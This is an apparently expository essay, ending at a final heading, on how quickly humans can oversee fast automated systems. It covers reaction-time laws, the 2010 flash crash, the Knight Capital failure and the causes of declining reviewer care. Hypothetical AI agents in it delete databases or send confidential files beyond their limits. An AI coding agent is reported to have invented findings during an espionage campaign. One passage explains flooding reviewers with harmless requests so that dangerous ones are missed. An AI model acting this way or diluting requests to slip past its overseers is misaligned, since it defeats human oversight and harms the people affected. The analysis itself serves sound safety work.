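Laboratory tests of simple reaction time leave out most of this, because the person knows what signal is coming and has only one response to make. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Participants took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on average, or 213 after correcting for screen and mouse delays. The researchers also measured how fast each person could tap a finger, and used this to estimate that detecting the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds. People aged 59 to 65 were only about 21 milliseconds slower than those under 25, because they took longer to move the finger, not to see the signal.

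Choosing between several responses takes longer. The Hick–Hyman law, named after the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman, says that average reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of equally likely choices. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the form that researchers now mostly use:

T = T₀ + a log₂(N)

Here N is the number of choices, T₀ is the time a person needs when there is only one, and a is the time that each doubling adds. Both constants depend on the task. If we assume that T₀ is 200 milliseconds and a is 150, then:

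- 2 choices take 200 + 150 × 1 = 350 milliseconds
- 4 choices take 200 + 150 × 2 = 500 milliseconds
- 16 choices take 200 + 150 × 4 = 800 milliseconds.

Hick's own version used log(N + 1). According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, he counted "no signal" as one more possibility and used data that the German researcher Merkel collected in 1885. Merkel's volunteers rested their fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger that matched the numeral they saw.

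Hyman showed that the probability of each signal also affects reaction time. When signals are not equally likely, the formula replaces log₂(N) with the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all signals, where p is each signal's probability. If one of four signals appears 85% of the time and the other three 5% each, the sum is about 0.85. The predicted average falls from 500 milliseconds to 327, mostly because people answer the common signal quickly. They still respond more slowly to the rare signals, which in a control room are often the dangerous ones.

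Hick's law does not always hold. Researchers cited in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* found that well-trained people respond equally fast however many choices they have. Part of the effect also comes from the design of the experiments, because each signal in a small set appears more often and has usually appeared more recently. When van 't Wout (2017), in *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, held frequency and recency constant for some signals, the effect of having more choices on responses to those signals shrank by about two-thirds but did not disappear. The reason response times rise has also long been disputed. Hick thought of a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, but *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming's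 reply that this explanation "will not wash".

Even if the law holds fully, a long list of options is seldom the reason a supervisor responds slowly. With the constants assumed above, choosing among 1,000 responses would take about 1.7 seconds. But the law describes people who already know which response belongs to which signal, and someone facing an unfamiliar alarm has to work that out first.

### Taking back control of a car

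Some automated cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. In one meta-analysis of 129 studies, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 7 metres during a simple reaction, 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and nearly 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

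The range is wide because the drivers were doing very different things. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used 519 averages from the meta-analysis and listed 18 variables that affect takeover time, including the driver's age, the urgency of the situation and whether another task occupied the driver's eyes or hands. If a designer allowed every driver the mean of 2.72 seconds, many would have too little time.

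Many of these experiments took place in simulators, and times in real cars can differ substantially. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined takeovers on real roads, including those from systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching. Many drivers took over without any request from the car, which left no starting signal to time them from, so the study worked back from the moment the system switched off to the driver's first action. This method does not measure how long a danger had been visible before the driver noticed it, which may be the longest part of the delay. A driver can also take over quickly but badly, by grabbing the wheel before understanding the traffic.

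### How much harm happens before the stop

If harmful actions continue at a steady rate and each does the same damage, then:

harm before the stop = actions per unit time × response lag × harm per action

If an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions a minute and its supervisor responds after 15 minutes, the agent will have taken 15,000 by then. Repairing them at $2 each would cost $30,000, or half as much if the supervisor responded in half the time.

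Halving the response lag saves much less if the worst action comes first and nobody can undo it. Suppose the agent's first action destroys the only copy of a database worth $1 million, and the 14,999 actions that follow before anyone responds cost $2 each. The total loss is about $1.03 million, and halving the lag reduces it by $15,000, or roughly 1.5%. To protect the database, someone would have to intervene before the first action, for example by requiring approval for it.

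A faster response can also come too late to help. If the agent has only 5,000 files to delete, it finishes in five minutes, so a person who responds in seven and a half minutes saves no more files than one who responds in 15.

A fast response helps most when the harm grows exponentially. If a fault causes one harmful action in the first minute, two in the second, four in the third and so on, it will have caused 65,535 after 16 minutes but only 255 after eight, so stopping it in half the time prevents more than 99% of the harm.

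### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, amid worry about Greece's debts. They then dropped much further in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share trading.

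At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official description of the program, which was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". The program therefore sold faster as the market got busier. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next minute would be 1,800, and if they exchanged 100,000, it would be 9,000.

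Much of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts among themselves, so the heavy volume did not mean, as it usually does, that plenty of people were willing to buy. These firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded about 27,000 contracts, nearly 2,000 a second, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The E-Mini had fallen 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

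At 2:45:28 an automatic system at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices steadied. An alert person can press a button in five seconds but can hardly find out why a market is collapsing, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the trading programs. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged other markets to adopt something similar.

The selling program ran for about 13 minutes before the pause. Someone at Waddell & Reed could presumably have stopped it in that time, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that it ran without human participation and had no price limit. A trader selling by hand might have slowed down when the price began to drop.

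It is hard to establish how much of the crash the program caused, because several things went wrong at once and outsiders cannot inspect the other algorithms that were trading that day.

After the market closed, the exchanges reversed some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. An investor who had sold at half the earlier price was below that threshold, so the sale stood.

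### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software fault. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order to which Knight agreed without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the program had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 and moved the counter elsewhere in 2005, without checking whether the old code still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had turned on the old feature, so when orders arrived with that switch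 set, the eighth server ran the old code with no counter to stop it.

Knight Capital's trading system received 212 ordinary customer orders and turned them into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. The loss averaged over $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight's staff had a chance to notice the problem before it did any harm. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of them 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old feature, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

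Senior staff noticed the trades when the market opened, because large positions were building up in one internal account, but understanding the trades took longer. The account collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, and it did not display the limits set for the account.

Deciding what to do was also hard, because Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too and increased the number of bad orders.

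The technicians seem to have taken that step because they were mistaken about which code was at fault, and telling them about the eighth server could have corrected the mistake. This part of the loss therefore fails the second half of the test for overload. Before that step, they didn't know the cause and needed time to find it, but they could have stopped the losses without finding it by disconnecting the program.

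Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short (sold without owning). If those positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in less than a second.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

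### Price swings shorter than a reaction

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to respond, but some price swings end before anyone can react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices for such swings. They counted a swing if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day on average. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds, about a ninth of a simple reaction time.

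Price swings longer than about a second followed a power law, meaning that large movements were rarer than small ones by a predictable amount. This pattern broke down as Johnson and colleagues included shorter swings, starting at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. They compare the first figure with the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate. They interpret this as a shift from people and machines setting prices together over longer periods to machines setting them alone in an "all-machine phase" below about a second.

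They support this with a model in which each trader chooses a strategy by looking at the last m price movements. The model has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and many programs end up using the same strategy. With m = 3 there are 16 strategies, so 100 traders average about six per strategy. Traders who share a strategy buy or sell together without intending to, and the price jumps. With m = 9 there are 1,024 strategies, and crowding is rare. The typical price movement grows in proportion to the number of traders when strategies are crowded, and roughly with the square root of that number when they aren't.

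The model reproduces the pattern, but Johnson and colleagues had no data on who made the trades. They acknowledged that other explanations might fit.

*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a single large order can cause a sudden price swing. The study found 5,529 swings in the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order had moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%, and in 40 to 45% a single order had moved it by the full 0.8% needed to count as a swing. A person could have placed such an order. In 2008 Goldman Sachs shares had 124 swings and Apple shares had nine. Braun and colleagues point out that Goldman had fewer offers to buy and sell waiting at each price, so a large order would move its price further. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, a serious weakness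 in a study of events that may last milliseconds.

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, a later study from the same group with much finer timing, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) examined 100 heavily traded stocks and found 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before a swing began, a sign that few traders were offering to deal. Most swings came just after the main trading session opened or closed. Henrichs and colleagues think traders cancel their standing offers, which leaves gaps, and the next order then moves the price across one. They don't rule out other causes.

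The rise between the two years is weak evidence that markets are becoming steadily less stable. A third of the 2021 swings happened on a single day, 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back. Of that day's 492 swings, 444 were in American Airlines shares.

Studies of what fast traders do during the swings have not settled the matter either. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq stocks in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* and called these traders' behaviour "ambiguous". Thin markets seem the better-supported explanation for many swings, though not necessarily all.

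Nobody can step in before a price swing ends, whatever starts it. Swings harm people whose trades happen to go through at the wrong price, and the harm isn't always brief. About a quarter of the swings Braun and colleagues studied had almost reversed after one further trade, but around 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the movement after 100 trades. Investors can protect themselves by setting the worst price they will accept when they place an order, but the order may then never go through.

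### Boyd's decision cycle

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. He thought that someone who completes the cycle faster than their opponent can win by changing the situation before the opponent acts. The opponent's action then no longer fits the situation, and after several rounds the opponent may be too confused to respond sensibly.

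Suppose an intruder in a computer network changes his approach every five minutes, and the defender needs 15 minutes to spot an approach and block it. By the time she blocks one, he has changed his approach three times. Her picture of the attack is wrong by then, but correcting it would help her for at most five minutes. Boyd also recommended deceiving opponents, so his theory covers more than overload.

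Boyd pointed to the air war over Korea, where American pilots shot down many more Soviet-built MiG-15s than they lost F-86s. He gave much of the credit to the F-86's wide view and its powered controls, which let pilots switch manoeuvres faster. But many of the American pilots were also better trained, and later estimates of their kill ratio are much lower than the wartime claims. Boyd presented his ideas mostly in briefings supported by historical examples. These are not a controlled test of whether a faster decision cycle caused the victories, because anyone who looks for cases where the faster side won can find some.

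The narrower claim that a response based on old information may not fit the present situation is hard to dispute, but how much this matters depends on the response. For example, a defender who disconnects the whole network doesn't need to know the intruder's latest approach.

Acting quickly is also dangerous for people who have misunderstood the situation. Knight would have lost less money if its technicians had waited before removing the new code.

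### The pace of computer attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The group used Anthropic's AI coding agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and then corrected it. A person at a keyboard couldn't match either rate, but the difference matters greatly to a defender. If the defender takes 15 minutes to respond, an attacker making two requests a second makes 1,800 in that time, while one making 2,000 a second makes 1.8 million. Knight's faulty program was closer to the higher rate.

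The number of requests is also a poor measure of harm, because many of them may achieve nothing. The AI sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the attackers had to check its results, and it had to wait for each decision they kept for themselves. The campaign as a whole therefore moved more slowly than its peak rate suggests. After detecting the activity, Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, closing accounts as it found them. All of this comes from Anthropic's account, and outside security researchers complained that it gave them little they could check.

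Official assessments describe a slower race between attackers and the people who repair software. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use in attacks had shrunk to days, and forecast that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Some maintainers working through Anthropic's reports found that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix. If such a flaw becomes public before it is repaired, attackers who need only days could exploit it before the fix is ready.

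### Can people set limits beforehand?

People may not need to match a machine's speed if they decide in advance what it may do and let another machine enforce the decision. They can take as long as they like to set the rule, which the second machine then enforces within milliseconds. A daily withdrawal limit of $500, for example, restricts how much a thief can take from a bank customer's account, even if the thief acts before the customer can respond.

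Knight is good evidence for this. Some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they passed a set limit on profit or loss. A similar control on the firm's total position could have stopped the faulty server within seconds. To set that limit, the firm needed to know only that it should never hold billions of dollars of shares it had not meant to buy. It did not need to foresee the missed server or the misplaced counter. A program that compared the orders going in with those coming out would also have caught the fault.

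Rules that target a particular cause are more fragile. Knight had a control that capped the gap between an order's price and the market price at 9.5%. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the trouble, and it would have let through any number of mistaken orders at ordinary prices. Ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data in live trading, losing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

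A limit can also operate as designed and still fail because circumstances have changed what it measures. The 2010 program kept its sales in proportion to trading volume, which would have been cautious on a normal day.

New kinds of action are the hardest to limit. A company might prevent mass deletions by capping its AI agent at 100 deletions an hour. But if the agent may also read files and send e-mail, it could send a confidential file to the wrong customer without breaking any rule, and nobody could take the message back. An attacker who knows the rules can stay just inside them, as a thief might withdraw $499 a day from an account with a $500 daily limit.

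The company could instead forbid everything it has not specifically allowed. That would stop many actions nobody had thought of, but also useful ones, and a person would have to decide which blocked actions to allow. If the agent asks often enough, that person will run out of time to read the requests.

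## Why care declines over many small decisions

A person who has enough time to read every request from an AI agent may still stop reading them. Suppose a reviewer gets 400 requests in a day and has a full minute for each. She studies the first and approves the 380th at a glance.

People usually call this decline in care fatigue, but the word covers five explanations. They differ on what makes a person less careful, and so on what would help.

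| Explanation | What makes her less careful | What should restore her care |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | A long time spent watching for rare signals | A rest, or more engaging work |
| Habituation | Seeing the same kind of request repeatedly | A request that looks different, or time away |
| Rarity | A very low share of dangerous requests | A higher share of dangerous requests |
| Depletion | The mental effort of earlier decisions | A rest |
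| Reasonable choice | Experience that reading almost never pays off | A reason to expect that it will |

All of these explanations predict that the 380th request gets less care than the first, so her approval log can't show which is right. An experiment can distinguish them by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. For example, if redesigning the request window made her start reading again, she probably hadn't run out of mental energy.

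### Watching for a rare signal

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test that copied their work. Volunteers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. According to the results he published in 1948, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. After that the miss rate rose only slightly.

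This decline in detection during monitoring is called the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth. Group averages usually drop steeply at first and then level off, as Mackworth's did, but few individuals follow that curve closely.

A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at recognising them, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by using the hit rate H (the share of real signals that she reports) and the false alarm rate F (the share of harmless events that she reports):

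sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

caution: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a watcher starts with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a caution of 0. An hour later her hit rate is 69%. If her false alarms have fallen to 7%, her sensitivity is still about 2 and her caution has risen to about 0.5. She can recognise signals as well as before but is more reluctant to report them. If her false alarms are still at 16%, her sensitivity has dropped to about 1.5.

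Much of the decline in these experiments may be a rise in caution. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study that found greater caution, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, but later studies using the same approach confirmed only the increases in caution and lapses.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think monitoring is hard and uses up a limited supply of attention, and performance does fall faster in many demanding tasks. Others think monitoring is boring and the mind drifts, which would explain why people sometimes do better with a second task or more varied work. A third group thinks people continually weigh the task against other things they could be thinking about. On that view, people could still pay attention but have less and less reason to.

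These theories differ on what should help. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* explains that a depleted watcher needs rest, while a bored one should improve if she has something to gain. Rewards improve performance, but Hemmerich and colleagues report one study in which the improvement was brief. Breaks can restore vigilance at least partly.

A more basic criticism is that laboratories create the problem by making people do monitoring tasks they did not choose and that have no consequences. Research on mammograms gives this some support, because it found that the ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall over time. But drivers who supervise automated cars do get worse at noticing critical events, so the decline is not confined to laboratories.

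It fits the reviewer less well than it fits a driver. Mackworth's volunteers could miss a double jump by looking away for a second, but a request stays on the reviewer's screen until she answers it.

### Seeing the same warning again

People respond less to a signal when it is repeated, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they saw the same computer warnings several times. Activity in the visual processing areas had already dropped sharply by the second showing.

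A weaker response could also come from general tiredness. To rule this out, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people at the same time of day for five days. The participants saw repeated warnings mixed with pictures of ordinary software, 20 of which were new each day. The researchers used the new pictures as a baseline, since tiredness should have weakened responses to them too. Responses to the repeated images fell more than responses to the new ones. Eye tracking showed that people also looked at fewer points per image, about nine on the first day and about seven on the fifth. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance, such as by turning red or jiggling.

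The scanner study did not test whether people who looked less also obeyed less. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field test with 102 students, who believed they were ranking phone apps. Each weekday the students chose three apps from an online store that listed the permissions each app required. The researchers had told them to reject any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording sound at any time or selling their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they knew the rule.

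One group always saw the same warning design, and the other saw designs that kept changing. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, the group that saw the same design rejected 55%, and the group that saw changing designs rejected 76%.

In the study's statistical model, each warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% for students who saw the unchanging design. But the average student saw about 71 warnings. Applying the reduction 71 times lowers the odds from 8:1 to about 1.2:1, which means the share of risky apps rejected falls from 89% to 54%.

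The other explanations don't account for the gap between the groups. The students saw only about five warnings a day, so long watches and mental exhaustion are unlikely causes. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so danger was not rare. Some students may have relaxed because nothing bad happened after they installed a risky app. That may explain part of the 11-point fall in the group that saw changing designs, but both groups had that experience, so it can't explain the 21-percentage-point difference the changing designs made.

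Time away may help too. The students were more likely to reject a risky app after a day or more without warnings, but the evidence was weak and would not have reached statistical significance in a stricter test. In the scanner study, people recovered only partly overnight.

It is often sensible for people to spend less time on a message they already know. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three showings. This becomes dangerous when the wording changes but the window looks the same. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the text of a message changed after people had seen it many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately.

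### Missing what is rarely there

Airport screeners and radiologists search for things that are rarely present. Of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America, three or four are likely to have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Mackworth's volunteers could miss a jump by looking away at the wrong moment, but a radiologist can't miss a tumour just that way, because each image stays in view until she moves on.

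People may miss a target because it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that established this. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

Care declines partly because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists never look directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss. Another reason is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

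But misses would rise even if everyone concentrated perfectly. Let p be the share of displays that contain a target. A searcher who wants to keep the total cost of her errors as low as possible should report a target only when the evidence for it is at least this many times stronger than the evidence against it:

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 1 when half of the displays contain a target and 99 when 1% do. At 1%, a searcher should dismiss many faint shapes that she should report at 50%, even though a few of them will be targets. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% returns to 1. A searcher can therefore miss rare targets without being careless, though she may be giving too little weight to the harm of a miss.

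*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have also found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and American airport security officers. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms.

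An attacker could make dangerous items rarer, and so easier to miss, by adding harmless ones, even if reviewers have enough time to check them all. Suppose that 20 of 40 items are dangerous and that reviewers miss 7% of those, or 1.4 on average. If someone adds 1,960 harmless items, only 1% of the items are dangerous. At Wolfe's miss rate for that share, reviewers would miss six of the 20. The miss rates come from a laboratory search task, so they are only a rough guide for contracts or approval prompts.

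### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or oxygen level moves outside set limits. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), by Barbara Drew and colleagues, reports 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the intensive care units of one American hospital. The researchers checked more than 12,000 alarms that signalled an irregular heart rhythm and judged 89% of them false.

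A nurse with two such patients would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, and spending a minute on each would take over three hours. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites studies with higher counts, in which intensive care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day, and reports that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms in the studies it cites were invalid.

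Checking an alarm is worthwhile if:

chance that it is real × harm that checking would prevent > cost of checking

Suppose a nurse takes a minute to check an alarm, and that minute away from other patients does 1 unit of harm. If checking a real alarm prevents 50 units of harm, checking does more good than harm when more than one alarm in 50 is real. If she has learned that a certain alarm is real once in 200 times, she does better to leave it until she is free. She can still hear it and respond, and she has no false belief about it.

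Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital for a study published in 2015. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. This pattern fits a decline in care over many small decisions, but habituation would also produce it, and so might workload, since a very sick patient can set off many alarms and also keep the nurse busy.

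People take some browser warnings more seriously than others. In the spring and early summer of 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded how users responded to about 25 million warnings. When the browser warned that a site might install malicious software, 7% of Firefox users and 23% of Chrome users continued anyway. When Chrome warned that it could not confirm a site's identity, 70% continued. Harmless but badly configured websites often trigger identity warnings, so it makes sense to take those warnings less seriously.

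Chrome users clicked through 82% of the most common type of identity warning, which appears when the browser doesn't recognise whoever vouched for the site. They clicked through 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which were much less common. They were also faster to click through the common type, doing so within 1.7 seconds about half the time, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This could mean that they had learned which warnings were harmless, or that they had stopped noticing the one they saw most often.

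Click-through rates can also make people look more careless than they are. Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again at each visit. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited a trusted one nine times would click through one of two warnings in Firefox but nine of ten in Chrome, with the same judgement.

Some dismissals are poorly informed. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about their reasons just after a real warning, and cited earlier work suggesting that many people don't understand these messages. A choice can also be reasonable for the person making it but bad for others. An employee who ignores a warning saves her own time, while her employer bears most of the harm from an intrusion.

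Past experience of harmless alerts is a poor guide to the next one if an attacker can choose which alert to set off. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine crew member whose cybersecurity display fills up with misconfigurations that nobody aboard can fix. He reasonably concludes that the display is mostly noise. An attacker who knew which alerts he ignores could hide among them.

### Does deciding use up mental energy?

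Most people who talk about fatigue probably have depletion in mind. The psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited store, which effort runs down. In a 1998 experiment, hungry students had to eat radishes while fresh chocolate cookies sat in front of them. They then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while students who had been free to eat the cookies lasted about 19. Researchers later extended the idea to choices and called the result decision fatigue.

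The most famous evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. The study suggested that tired judges fell back on the easier decision, which was to refuse. Refusing a request keeps the prisoner where he is, and refusals took about five minutes, compared with about seven for approvals.

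Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. They learned that boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer won parole 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. The original team replied that the pattern remained after they took lawyers into account. The figures partly support them, because moving from prisoners with lawyers to those without would lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, far less than the fall from 65% to nearly zero.

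Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that sensible planning could produce part of the remaining fall. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can tell roughly from the file how long a case will take. She has time for a five-minute refusal but not a seven-minute approval, so she leaves any case she is likely to approve until the afternoon. The last case before lunch is then a refusal, even if she isn't tired.

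The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that if hunger or tiredness changed decisions this much, everyone would have noticed long ago and arranged their lives around it. Later research on courts has had mixed results.

Large replications have found little support for the underlying theory. An earlier summary of published experiments put the average effect of depletion at 0.62 standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,141 people, following a plan fixed in advance, and found an effect of 0.04. Another project, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, found 0.06 in 2021. Neither result differed clearly from zero. Defenders of the theory argued that the 2016 task was not tiring enough, and a smaller project with a different task did find an effect, of about 0.1. If depletion is real, it seems much weaker than the early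 experiments suggested.

Laboratory tasks last only minutes, so they can't show what a full day of difficult decisions does. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied 231,076 calls to Sweden's medical advice line. The 174 nurses who handled the calls used a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needed to see someone. A journal had accepted the analysis plan before the researchers saw the data, so they couldn't search for a pattern afterwards.

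The main comparison used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups drew calls from the same queue in nearly random order. If decisions wear people out, the morning nurses should have given their usual rating for that kind of complaint more often, and should have chosen higher ratings to be safe.

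They did neither to any meaningful extent. Urgency differed by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and how often they used their usual rating showed no clear difference. Comparing calls before and after breaks did not support decision fatigue either. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

In the same records, the share of calls that nurses gave the highest rating rose from 14.8% at about eight in the morning to 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the mix of callers changed, partly because ordinary clinics close in the evening, but someone looking only at the time of day could easily have mistaken the rise for decision fatigue.

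They also complain that the theory is too flexible. Researchers have used it to explain why, later in the day, doctors prescribe more antibiotics and surgeons recommend fewer operations. Almost any change over a day can be called the easy option after someone has observed it. Many researchers still accept the idea. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* reviewed 23 articles, 13 of them about healthcare, and *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* still cites the parole study as notable evidence.

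The Swedish study has limits. It measured whether ratings shifted, not whether they were correct, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. The nurses also had software that guided them through each call. Nobody asked them how tired they felt, and the researchers had to infer shifts and breaks from gaps between calls.

### What remains of fatigue

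The Swedish nurses are a good test of depletion because their work largely removes the other four causes. Each call came from a different person with a different problem, so there was little to habituate to. About one call in six was highly urgent, so serious cases were common enough to make listening worthwhile. A nurse's attention also drifts less easily from a caller than from a clock hand. Under these conditions, the nurses showed almost none of the expected decline.

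Tired people may still decide worse than rested ones. Someone who has been awake all night does worse at monitoring tasks, and the nurses worked ordinary shifts with breaks. But there is little good evidence that a few hours of decisions will by themselves make people careless.

Rarity and habituation have the strongest support, because experiments on each have changed the suspected cause directly. The vigilance decrement occurs in many monitoring tasks, though much of it may be a growing reluctance to respond. When most alarms are false, people almost certainly ignore some of them by reasonable choice, but this is hard to measure because people who have learned to ignore an alarm behave the same way as people who have stopped noticing it.

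A reviewer of approval prompts faces nearly all the conditions that make people less careful. The prompts look alike, very few are dangerous, and reading one hardly ever changes her answer. Redesigning the prompts would help for a while if she has become habituated to them. It would help much less if she has correctly learned that they are nearly always harmless, because a new design doesn't make them any more dangerous. A long break would help only a little in either case.

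### Login requests sent until someone accepts

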